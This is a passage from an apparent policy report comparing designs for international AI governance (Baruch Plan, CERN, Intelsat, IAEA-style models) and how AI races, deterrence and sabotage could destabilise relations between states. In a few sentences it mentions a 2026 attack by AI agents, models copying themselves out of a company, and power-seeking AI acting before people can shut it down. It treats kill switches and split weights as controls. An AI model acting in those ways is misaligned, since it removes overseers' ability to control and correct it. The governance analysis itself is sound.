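A club of friendly countries excludes its members' main rival. A more ambitious approach would create an international body that rivals could join, to run the most dangerous work or at least check it. Governments have created or proposed several such bodies for other technologies, and most plans for AI copy one of them.

### A monopoly on dangerous work

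In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it expected others to build them. A committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, took advice from a panel led by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company. The Acheson–Lilienthal report, completed that March, rejected the idea of letting each country run its own nuclear plants under inspection. The same plant could make fuel for power stations or material for bombs, so inspectors would have had to guess at a government's intentions.

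The report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and run every plant able to make bomb material. Countries could still do safer work, such as producing isotopes for medicine. Violations would be easy to recognise, because any other enrichment plant would break the rules whatever its purpose. The authority would spread its plants around the world, so if a government seized those on its territory, other countries would have plants on theirs to respond with.

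President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations on June 14. Baruch added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no great power could veto it. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban and destroy atomic bombs and then discuss controls. He also refused to give up the veto. On December 30 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and the plan was never adopted.

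Each side was asking the other to take the first risk. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory, stop its programme while the United States still had bombs, and trust a body in which America's friends had a majority. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs with no way of knowing whether anyone else was building them. Baruch's additions made agreement harder but probably didn't determine the outcome. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and his scientists tested a bomb four years later.

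In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a similar monopoly for AI. Members of their Multinational AGI Consortium would ban the development of advanced AI everywhere outside it. As in the nuclear plan, inspectors would only have to find a large training run, not work out what it was for. But Hausenloy and colleagues do not address how governments would agree on the ban, which is where the Baruch Plan failed. An American government would probably want to keep its best models until China had opened its data centres, and China would want the United States to give up those models first.

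### A shared laboratory

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, avoided this problem because its convention forbids military work. Twelve countries signed the convention in 1953, largely because none could easily afford the biggest accelerators alone. The convention also requires CERN to make its results public. Each member has one vote, and contributions depend on national income. Members can leave, as Spain did in 1969 before rejoining in 1983.

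People use the phrase "CERN for AI" for different things. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, applied it in February 2025 to Europe's planned Gigafactories, which would share computing power without a joint research programme. The Oxford partnership of middle powers is closer to CERN itself. Abecassis and colleagues suggest a few central sites. Members would contribute money, chips, data or staff and receive rights to the models in proportion to their contributions. The founders would decide the voting rules and whether to license the models or release them openly.

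Abecassis and colleagues hope to attract leading researchers home. They count 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. The 87 include people who grew up in France or India and have spent their careers in California, so the number who would move is probably much smaller.

An AI project would differ from CERN in two ways. Particle physicists can publish freely because their results have little immediate commercial or military value, whereas a frontier AI project would have to guard its models. Its costs would also rise much faster. CERN's members together pay about 1.2 billion Swiss francs a year. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of a leading training run will grow from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, but warn that the underlying method is unreliable.

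Joint scientific projects can include rivals, but they can also be very slow. The United States, China, Russia and four other partners agreed in 2006 to build ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, and have kept working together through years of political hostility. They originally planned to switch it on in 2016, but its managers now expect research to begin in 2034, a delay that would make an AI project irrelevant.

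### A consortium with weighted votes

In the 1960s the United States dominated satellite communications but shared control of the technology through Intelsat, an international organisation that built and owned the first worldwide satellite network. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, gives two reasons for this decision. The American government wanted a quick success in the space race, and it feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a private network that served only rich countries.

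In August 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements. Votes depended on each country's international telephone traffic, which gave the United States 60.1%. Its share could never fall below 50.5%, so nothing could pass without it. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% of the votes, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans. If a dispute about matters such as budgets or launches lasted more than 60 days, the additional share needed fell to 8.5%, exactly the combined share of Canada, Japan and Australia. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

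Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every inhabited continent in time to broadcast the 1969 moon landing. The United States had received favourable terms at the start in return for a promise to renegotiate them. The permanent agreements of 1973 capped the American share of the votes at 40% and took management away from Comsat, the American company that had run the system. Intelsat later lost much of its business to regional satellites and fibre-optic cables, and its members privatised it in 2001.

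Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) draws on this history to propose an "Intelsat for AGI" (artificial general intelligence). It would have nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could buy in later. Taiwan would not be a founder, which might make it easier for China to join, although the project would depend on Taiwanese chips.

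The project would hire existing companies to build its models and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than those companies would otherwise attempt. Members would need its permission for any run above 10²⁷ operations, slightly more than the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Countries that respected this limit without joining would get cheap access to some models and a share of the profits, while those that ignored it would lose all AI-related trade. Forethought accepts that bigger runs would speed up development, but thinks this is worth it if the project can slow down or stop at the most dangerous stage.

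The United States would hold 52% of the equity, the other founders 15% between them, and all countries in good standing 10%. Later investors could buy the remaining 23%, but companies among them would get no vote. Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders under the main proposal, but only two-thirds of the votes under the draft treaty in its appendix.

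The founders' separate consent matters more than it seems. If companies bought the whole 23%, only 77% of the equity would carry votes, and the United States' 52% would give it 67.5% of those votes, just over two-thirds. Under the draft treaty's rule, it could then make every major decision without any ally's support.

Forethought also proposes physical safeguards against an American takeover. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches. If the technology allowed it, each of these countries would hold an encrypted part of the model's weights, and six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them.

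The draft has no exit clause. It requires a permanent arrangement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* supports a time limit because the first such project might gain something like the powers of a world government. In the 1960s, though, the United States expected its lead in satellites to shrink, so it gave up influence it was likely to lose anyway. If AI systems were improving themselves by the deadline, the leading country might expect its advantage to grow and have much less reason to renegotiate.

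The United States depends more on its allies now than it did then, especially for chip-making machines, and the allies could use that dependence to demand a share of control. Forethought admits that many of the threats they might make look far-fetched today. It expects the threats to become more credible if American leaders come to believe that AI is about to improve itself very rapidly, but it thinks those leaders are more likely to see AI as a technology like electricity or the internet.

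### An inspectorate

After the Baruch Plan failed, governments settled for a weaker body, the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957. It checks nuclear material that countries and companies still own. Its board has 35 members with one vote each. The board can report a violation to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also lets a country leave with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

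President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. Inspections are part of the reason, but so are American promises to defend countries such as Germany and Japan, which could otherwise have built their own.

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, applies this model to AI in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. National regulators would license and monitor frontier developers, while an International AI Agency would monitor the regulators and align their rules. A separate agreement would give countries access to the best chips only if they accepted oversight, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers help with civilian nuclear power to countries that give up nuclear weapons. Belfield wants to combine this inspectorate with a joint project in which the United States and its allies develop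 frontier models together.

An inspectorate is easier to join than a monopoly because nobody has to hand over a model or a data centre. For the same reason, it leaves the competition in place. Inspectors can't keep a powerful country in an agreement it no longer wants. In 2018 the United States left the nuclear deal with Iran while the International Atomic Energy Agency was still reporting that Iran was complying.

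### Monitored sites that several parties can shut down

Other plans would leave more of the work to states but move the hardware. *Article V Chip Consolidation*, part of a draft treaty, would bring every chip cluster above a small size, and the vast majority of AI chips, into monitored facilities. Countries would check each other's compliance, which should be fairly easy for large data centres because intelligence agencies probably know where they are.

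A 2026 proposal adds a way for several parties to stop the work. An international body would gather most frontier compute into a few sites, develop the most advanced models there and let states use them for approved purposes. It could cut off access for any state that broke the rules. Members could switch off a site without the body's consent if perhaps 30% of them agreed. As a last resort, a single state could attack a site with missiles, so the sites would be built far from cities.

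The model for the body's executive is the European Coal and Steel Community, which France, West Germany, Italy and the Benelux countries created in 1951, partly to make another war between them impossible. Its High Authority could give binding orders to coal and steel companies and fine them, but the companies kept their mines and mills. Member governments still decided the hardest questions, and in 1959 they refused the High Authority's request for emergency powers to cut coal production.

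A 30% threshold makes it easy to stop a dangerous project, but it also lets three members out of ten switch off services that hospitals and banks depend on, or threaten to do so during an unrelated dispute. Raising the threshold would reduce that danger but make it easier for some members to protect a project that frightened the rest. Separate switches for training and for services to customers would help, but the same chips can do both.

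The table compares the five designs. Where an AI proposal leaves something open, the entry gives the precedent's rule in italics.

| | World monopoly | Shared laboratory | Consortium | Inspectorate | Monitored sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Precedent** | Baruch Plan | CERN | Intelsat | IAEA | Coal and Steel Community |
| **Members** | Ideally all states | Middle powers | Nine founders, others by investment | Ideally all states | Any willing state |
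| **Voting** | *No veto over punishment* | *One state, one vote* | By equity, with 52% for the United States | *One vote for each board member* | More votes needed for harsher measures |
| **Ownership** | The international body | Members jointly | Investors | Existing owners | *Existing owners* |
| **Control of models** | The international body | Members, probably through licences | The project, with weights split among founders | Developers | The international body |
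| **Enforcement** | A ban on all other advanced work | Little power over outsiders | Trade exclusion and kill switches | Reports, and loss of access to chips | Loss of access, off-switches, then force |
| **Exit** | *Seizing local plants* | *By giving notice* | No clause, but new terms by 2045 | *Three months' notice* | Off-switches and strikes would still threaten local sites |

The designs with the strongest enforcement are also the hardest to leave. That makes members' promises more believable, but it also gives countries more reason to hesitate before joining.

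### One project or several

A shared laboratory of middle powers would increase the number of frontier projects by adding one to those in the United States and China. An inspectorate would leave the number unchanged, while the world monopoly, the consortium and the monitored sites would reduce it, in some cases to one. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines a smaller merger, in which Western countries combine their leading developers into a single project. It concludes that the overall effect is very unclear, because most of the consequences could be good or bad.

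A merged project could develop AI faster because it would have more chips. If three equal developers pooled theirs, their largest training run could be three times as big. With runs growing fourfold a year, each developer would need nine or ten months to reach that size alone. But a single project would probably be more bureaucratic and would try fewer ideas. China might also merge its own developers, or try to slow the Western project by blockading Taiwan.

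If the merger increased the West's lead, the project could afford to pause for longer when its systems became dangerous. It would also have no domestic rivals to overtake it during safety tests. Yet a government that had created the project to beat China might find a pause politically harder. Competing companies check each other's products and publish safety research to look responsible, and a single project would have less reason to do either.

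Whether merging projects would make model weights more secure depends on how attackers respond. If three projects each had a 10% chance of having their weights stolen in a given year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one theft would be about 27%. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more help from government security services. In this example, it would be less secure only if it attracted so many more attacks, or grew so large, that its own risk rose above 27%. Forethought thinks a merger would probably keep weights from less capable thieves but might do little to stop China, which has the skill and a strong motive to steal them.

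A single project would more clearly concentrate power, since it would have no competitor able to expose its misconduct and less reason to sell its best models to the public. It would also be closer to the government, which could make a coup easier. Designers could add checks, such as letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models. Forethought worries that the project could drop these policies once it was powerful, whereas a company with rivals has to keep serving customers to survive. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay against a single project, concedes that decentralised development may make it harder to agree on high safety standards.

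Forethought's best guess is that a single Western project would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. That view depends on its researchers' estimate that the risk of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals is below 10%, and on their belief that governments could fairly easily regulate competition among Western companies. Someone who put the risk at 50% would care more about the chance to pause that a single project might offer. The assumption about regulation also looks weaker now than in 2024, since the United States still has no federal law that limits the pace of development.

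Forethought's later plan for an international project, by a different researcher, tentatively favours centralisation. The main difference is that several governments would watch each other. But if the United States can win most votes alone, the main safeguards are the kill switches and divided weights, which nobody has tested against a government determined to get round them.

Intermediate designs could keep some competition. A central project could do only pretraining and safety tests, then pass its models to competing companies to adapt and sell. Alternatively, regulators could make the leading developer sell its rivals any model trained with at most a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model. If effective compute grows 24-fold a year, as in the earlier example, rivals would stay about nine months behind. However, this second design would spread dangerous models to more places,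 giving thieves more targets.

### Does agreement need a crisis?

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British policy institute Chatham House, that rapid progress on any global system may have to wait for a disaster that makes inaction untenable. They argue that the United States has little reason to accept international limits on its own companies when it can regulate them itself, and that China can't accept outside inspection of confidential weights and training methods. They don't think better summits will change this.

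Chatham House compares three past crises:

| Crisis | What followed | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Stricter bank rules and a new Financial Stability Board | Every major economy suffered, and central banks already had the powers to act |
| WannaCry cyberattack, 2017 | British reforms, but little international change | Experts could respond quickly, but no international body was in charge |
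| COVID-19 pandemic | A weak international agreement | Countries blamed each other, and the World Health Organization could not enforce anything |

Chernobyl fits the same pattern. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September members of the International Atomic Energy Agency had adopted conventions on reporting accidents and helping affected countries. They could move quickly because they already had an organisation to negotiate through.

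The size of a crisis doesn't guarantee a response. Official figures put deaths from COVID-19 at more than 7 million, and estimates of excess deaths start at 19 million. The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki was an extremely vivid warning about nuclear weapons, but the Baruch Plan still failed 16 months later. A crisis isn't always necessary either. No accident preceded CERN or Intelsat, whose members joined because they wanted accelerators and satellites. Disasters seem to matter more for agreements that restrict something than for those that build something.

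The attack by OpenAI's agents in 2026 was a small test of the argument. It helped prompt Amodei's call for a slowdown, and the voluntary White House Accord followed 17 days later, but only American companies signed it. Chatham House would probably have predicted this, since the incident did not harm all the major powers and no international body had authority over it.

Waiting for a crisis is dangerous if the first one is too large to recover from. Mengesha points out that nuclear and health agencies learned to coordinate over decades of accidents and outbreaks, and that there may not be as much time with AI. He proposes a registry in which developers, cloud companies and governments would record in advance what they would do in particular emergencies, such as a model copying itself out of a company. Some might post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act. He thinks openness about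 these plans could help a great deal, even without a treaty.

Other researchers doubt that cooperation is deadlocked. Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, argues that attention to the contest between the United States and China hides a network of smaller arrangements. In these, countries with similar problems use AI together to solve them, without first adopting the same regulations.

Partial agreements can grow. The Coal and Steel Community began with six countries and two industries and developed into the European Union. The Montreal Protocol first required countries to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals, and three years later its members agreed to phase them out. But some agreements lapse, as the naval limits of 1922 did in 1936, six years after they were extended to cruisers. Cooperation on uses of AI may also never lead to limits on frontier development, because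 sharing a flood-forecasting tool, for example, doesn't require anyone to give up an advantage.

The two views have similar practical implications. Chatham House wants governments to prepare for a crisis by drafting modular treaties, setting up emergency channels between rivals and giving their AI safety institutes the power to respond. It also recommends leaving the hardest questions, such as enforcement, until later. That would make an early draft easier to agree on, as Intelsat's interim agreements were. But the Baruch Plan collapsed over enforcement, so a draft that leaves it out may settle only the easier questions.

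### What the precedents cannot show

Only a handful of cases are relevant, and people chose them as examples knowing how they had turned out. Supporters of joint projects usually mention CERN and rarely the European Launcher Development Organisation, which six European countries and Australia set up in the 1960s to build a rocket. Britain made the first stage, France the second and West Germany the third. The rocket never put a satellite into orbit, and the governments abandoned it in 1973. Counting failures fairly might make a joint AI project look much less promising, but nobody knows how many attempts to include.

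None of the successful cases required a leading power to share a technology that it expected to decide the balance of power. The Coal and Steel Community comes closest, because coal and steel were the basis of military strength. But West Germany had lost a war and was still under Allied occupation when it signed, whereas the United States and China would be negotiating as rivals, either of which could refuse.

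The other large difference is the amount of private investment in AI. The American government owned the country's nuclear weapons plants in 1946, and CERN had no commercial competitors. Even Intelsat depended on rockets that only governments had. When Congress created Comsat in 1962, AT&T had launched one experimental satellite. Comsat raised $200 million from investors, about $2 billion in today's money, whereas Chatham House cites an industry estimate that the largest cloud companies would spend $527 billion on capital projects in 2026 alone. AI companies already have data centres and customers, and the American constitution would require the government to compensate them for any property it took.

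## How does each path affect stability between states?

If rival powers can't agree to build advanced AI together, they will keep building it separately, with or without common limits. Both courses carry some risk of war. Without limits, a state may attack because it fears a rival is about to pull far ahead. With agreed limits, a state that complies may be badly exposed if another cheats or leaves.

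### The security dilemma

States arm themselves because they can't be sure anyone else will protect them. In a security dilemma, each side's precautions alarm the other, and both can end up frightened and heavily armed even if neither wanted a war. Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the danger is greatest when attacking is easier than defending and when states can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Fortresses, for example, cause little alarm because they can't cross a border.

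A model that finds flaws in a country's own software can also find them in another country's, and the data centre that runs it looks the same from outside, so seeing the data centre doesn't reassure a rival that the model is for defence. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers by security specialists, Sarah Kreps points out that much of the progress lies in code, data and private computing clusters, which a rival can't count the way it counts missiles. In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe want leading states and companies to form a cartel that makes military AI recognisable, perhaps through separate hardware or watermarks. But a state would still have to worry that a rival was running military models on its civilian chips.

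Kreps draws the unusual conclusion that a faster race could be safer, provided it is open. She thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when governments can only guess at one another's abilities and intentions. Between 1945 and 1962, similar uncertainty about nuclear weapons contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A faster race would shorten the period before AGI, and AGI might then help governments predict how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions.

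Her argument depends on governments being able to see one another's test results and how much computing they have. Rendall and colleagues expect competitors in a race to become more secretive, which would make that less likely. Even complete openness would not remove every reason to fight.

### Why a fast shift in power can lead to war

War destroys lives and property, so there should always be some division of a disputed prize that both sides would prefer to fighting. James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why rational leaders sometimes fail to find one.

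One reason is that states know things about themselves that they can't credibly reveal. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russians' mistake. The Russians would not have believed a boast, and explaining the war plan would have spoiled it.

The commitment problem can also cause a war, even when both sides know everything. Suppose two states, one of them declining, divide a prize worth 1 in each of ten periods. The winner of a war would get the whole prize in every remaining period, but fighting would reduce the declining state's payoff by 0.1. If the declining state fights in the first period, it has a 0.5 chance of winning, so war is worth 10 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 4.9 to it.

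If the rising state's rival waits, the rising state can let it have the whole prize in the first period, which is worth 1. From then on, the rising state will offer only what its rival could get by fighting at that point. The rising state might promise more today, but nothing would make it keep the promise once it was stronger.

| Declining state's chance of winning after one period | Most that peace can offer | Value of war now | Result |
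|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 + (9 × 0.10 − 0.1) = 1.8 | 4.9 | War |
| 0.45 | 1 + (9 × 0.45 − 0.1) = 4.95 | 4.9 | Peace |

War becomes rational for the declining state if its chance of winning will drop below about 0.44 in a single step. The speed of the decline matters more than its total size. If the chance instead fell by 0.05 each period until it reached 0.10, the rising state could offer enough to keep the peace in every period, even though the declining state would end up just as weak as in the first row.

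The example assumes that both states value future periods as much as the present one and are neither attracted to risk nor averse to it. Both know that the shift is coming and that only war can stop it. The rising state sets the terms, and it can't concede more than the whole prize in the first period. In Fearon's general version, the periods never end and each state values the next period at a fraction δ of the present one. If the rising state's chance of victory is about to increase from p₁ to p₂, and war would cost the declining state c, the declining state attacks when

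δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

With δ = 0.9, c = 0.1 and p₁ = 0.5, this happens if p₂ is above about 0.56, almost the same threshold as in the ten-period example.

The declining state in this model fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, rather than a later attack by its rival. German leaders had this kind of fear about Russia's growing army in 1914. Fearon doubts that it alone caused the First World War, but he thinks it made them much more willing to risk war.

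Recursive self-improvement could produce the kind of sudden shift in power that makes war rational, if a lead in AI quickly became a military lead. Pacing development allows time for safety research, and it also leaves more room for a bargain because relative power changes more slowly. The leading country could also give up some of its new strength by sharing access to its models, much as European powers once expected a state that gained territory to let its neighbours gain some too.

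However, new ideas may take a long time to become military power. Writing about AGI in the Perry World House collection, Fearon notes that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm would need factories, training and thousands of decisions by people who disagree. If he is right, military power will usually shift more slowly than AI models improve. Cyberattacks are the most likely exception, since they need no new factories.

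### Three dangers of a race

In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues described three dangers of a race to superintelligence. The simplest is that a government that starts a race because it fears being second may end up second anyway, since at most one country can come first.

A race would also raise the risk of war by speeding up the automation of warfare and leaving leaders less time to think in a crisis. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons, but a weaker state that was losing ground might be tempted to automate that control. The Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand" system, designed to make retaliation possible even if a first strike had killed the country's leaders.

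Rendall and colleagues also expect rivals to disagree about who is stronger, because tests of AI are imprecise. A state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its opponent had broken into its military networks, so both sides could expect to win. A crisis over Taiwan would be especially dangerous because the island makes so many of the world's advanced chips.

The third danger, losing control of the AI, has no close parallel in earlier arms races. A race would leave less time and money for safety research and make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together on it. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least a 50% chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. People might face a security dilemma with such a system, because they would fear that it was about to gain the upper hand and it would have reason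 to act before they shut it down.

Some supporters of racing believe it would reduce this last danger. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that an American lead would allow the United States to slow down at the critical moment and make its systems safe. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumes China would not attack first. The bargaining example strengthens this objection, because a lead large enough to allow a long pause would also frighten a rival.

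They still have doubts about whether a preventive attack is likely. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not destroy a rival's programme. It is also hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war with a nuclear power over something that appears harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. Leaders are also less likely to dismiss superintelligence now that the two presidents have put AI on a summit agenda.

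### Would AI cancel nuclear deterrence?

The case for a preventive attack is much weaker if nuclear weapons would still protect the country that fell behind. Fearon thinks they would. In his paper for Perry World House, he argues that nuclear weapons transformed war by letting a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion.

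AI could end this protection by enabling either a first strike that destroyed every enemy weapon or a near-perfect defence against the weapons that survived. A first strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombs at nearly the same time, without any realistic rehearsal. Suppose the defender has 300 weapons and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, three weapons will survive on average, and the chance that none will is about 5%. Even with a 99.9% chance of destroying each weapon, the attacker would have a 26% chance of losing at least one city.

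The defender can also respond by building decoys, disconnecting its command systems from other networks or, in one suggestion that Fearon passes on, moving missile submarines into inland waters such as Lake Baikal or Lake Superior. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled into a port. Russia has already developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

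In the ten-period example, whether the declining state fights depends heavily on the cost of war. If war cost it 4 instead of 0.1, fighting now would be worth only 1, no more than it could get by accepting the whole prize in the first period. At any higher cost it would prefer peace, even if its chance of winning were about to fall from 0.5 to 0.1. A nuclear war would cost more than holding almost any prize for four periods is worth.

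An article in Lawfare questions the idea of winning the race to AGI. It argues that the winner will not rule the world if nuclear deterrence survives, and that if AGI undermines deterrence, it will gravely threaten international security whoever wins.

But deterrence depends on what leaders believe as well as on what is technically possible. Karl Mueller argues in the Perry World House collection that a state might attack because it wrongly thought its rival was close to being able to disarm it. Fearon accepts that AI could make a first strike somewhat more likely to succeed, and that the weapons states built in response would create new dangers. He worries more about individuals and small groups using AI to make biological weapons, which nuclear deterrence does little to prevent.

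Rendall and colleagues add that a threat is not improbable just because it is hard to imagine. Fearon's argument is convincing for AI systems whose abilities people can roughly foresee, because hiding a submarine is much easier than finding every submarine at once. The argument is less reassuring about a system far more capable than any human, and Fearon says he has no considered view on whether AI might escape control.

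### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a form of deterrence aimed at AI projects themselves. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They call it "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Their argument has five steps:

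1. A rival's bid for superintelligence would threaten a state's survival, whether the rival kept control of the system or lost it.
2. The threatened state would notice the bid in time.
3. It could disable the project, first by covert sabotage and then, if necessary, by open cyberattacks or strikes on data centres.
4. It would be willing to do this despite the risk of retaliation.
5. Because each great power knows all this, none will make the bid.

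Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already more or less in this situation and should make it more stable. They reject a voluntary moratorium because nobody could enforce it, and they reject an American project to monopolise superintelligence because it would invite sabotage.

The second step may be the weakest. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025) that rivals can observe AI progress far less clearly than a missile launch. Even METR's evaluators inside Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence, and a foreign intelligence service would usually know less than they did.

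False alarms could be common. Suppose one suspicious project in twenty is a real bid for superintelligence, and an intelligence service detects 90% of the real bids but also raises an alarm about 10% of the other projects. About two in three alarms would then be false. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply that large data centres are hard to hide and that states could allow inspections by AI systems that report only whether a project breaks the rules. Inspections would help, but they need the kind of cooperation that MAIM is supposed to make less necessary.

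The proposal also needs a red line, a point at which sabotage becomes justified. Its main concern is recursive self-improvement, and it calls for states to distinguish projects that attempt it from acceptable uses of AI. But companies already use AI in much of their research, and automation can increase gradually, without any obvious moment for a rival to act. An unclear line can still deter a cautious government, but it is less useful for restraining several competing companies, each of which may think its own next step is too small to provoke anyone.

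Sabotage might not achieve much either. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, and Iran replaced them. A developer can even more easily restore a copy of its model and continue on other chips. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, however, expect attackers to have further options, including threats against targets other than AI. They also doubt that burying data centres would protect them, because construction would take three to five times as long, giving rivals time to interfere.

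If covert sabotage fails, the next steps are much more dangerous. Iran's strikes on Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026 showed that such sites are vulnerable, but a Chinese missile strike on one in Texas would be an attack on a nuclear power's own territory. "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, recommends that governments agree in advance on what each level of attack means and build large data centres away from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. A lower death toll would make the threat of a strike more believable, but it would also make it more tempting to strike on weak evidence.

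*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) suggests making AI systems and their supporting infrastructure more resilient. A rival gains little by attacking a country that can absorb the damage and recover, and a country that expects to recover has less reason to strike first. But resilience would not end the AI race, and would make it harder to stop a project that was about to cause a disaster.

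### How agreements can fail

Both competition and an agreement to limit AI could destabilize relations between states. An agreement could lead to war if a member secretly broke it, if it collapsed suddenly, or if it angered countries outside it.

Secret breakout is a risk for any agreement with weak verification. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, in the 1970s while building an illegal programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. When anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, the government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. An AI agreement could leave its honest members further behind than open competition would, since they would have stopped while the cheat continued. If they then discovered a secret project close to success, that might cause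 the panic the agreement was meant to prevent.

An agreement can also allow the potential for a sudden shift in power to grow. Suppose it caps the size of training runs but lets members keep buying chips, and each member's stock doubles every year. After three years, a member that left could begin a training run eight times as large as any it could have attempted at the start. Every member would know this and have a reason to leave first. Capping the number of chips as well would reduce the jump, as would a long notice period if inspectors stayed until it ended.

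The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran shows how tense the collapse of an agreement can be. The deal kept Iran about a year away from having enough enriched uranium for a bomb. After the United States withdrew in 2018, Iran gradually exceeded the deal's limits, and in early 2023 an American official estimated that it would need only about 12 days. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The short warning time gave them less opportunity to wait, but they might have attacked anyway, perhaps sooner, if there had never been a deal, so the case does not prove that the agreement made things worse.

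Countries that an agreement excludes or humiliates may cooperate against it. The Treaty of Versailles in 1919 banned Germany from having tanks and military aircraft. The Soviet Union had not been invited to the peace conference, and in the 1920s it let Germany secretly train pilots at Lipetsk and tank crews near Kazan. An AI agreement between the United States and China could have a similar effect on countries that saw it as a plan to keep the best systems for those two countries. India has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considers discriminatory, and it tested nuclear devices in 1974 and 1998.

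Bargains over AI are also difficult because the things being traded are themselves sources of power. Fearon gives the example of Finland, which refused in 1939 to give Stalin some small islands near Leningrad, partly because it expected him to use them to demand more. The Winter War followed. The United States might similarly refuse to trade chips for Chinese restraint if it thought the chips would give China more leverage in the next negotiation. In Fearon's analysis, this problem leads to war only when even the smallest possible concession causes a large jump in power, which suggests that making concessions in small steps is a partial solution. A government can deliver chips in small batches and stop if the other side breaks its word, but it can't do that with a model's weights, which are useful only as a whole.

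Some cooperation avoids most of these problems. Rendall and colleagues note that during the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Each side was safer if the other had better locks, so neither had to trust the other's promises. Sharing research on keeping AI under control could work the same way, except where the research also made the systems more capable.

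### The US–China incident channel

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a way to warn each other about AI incidents. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, quotes China's Commerce Ministry as saying that officials held their first AI dialogue during trade talks that month. Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Washington for three days. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting due by November.

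China confirmed both plans. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The memorandum may prove just as important, since an accident involving AI could look like a military attack.

On November 10 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US-China dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. By early December neither government appeared to have announced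 that the November meeting had taken place.

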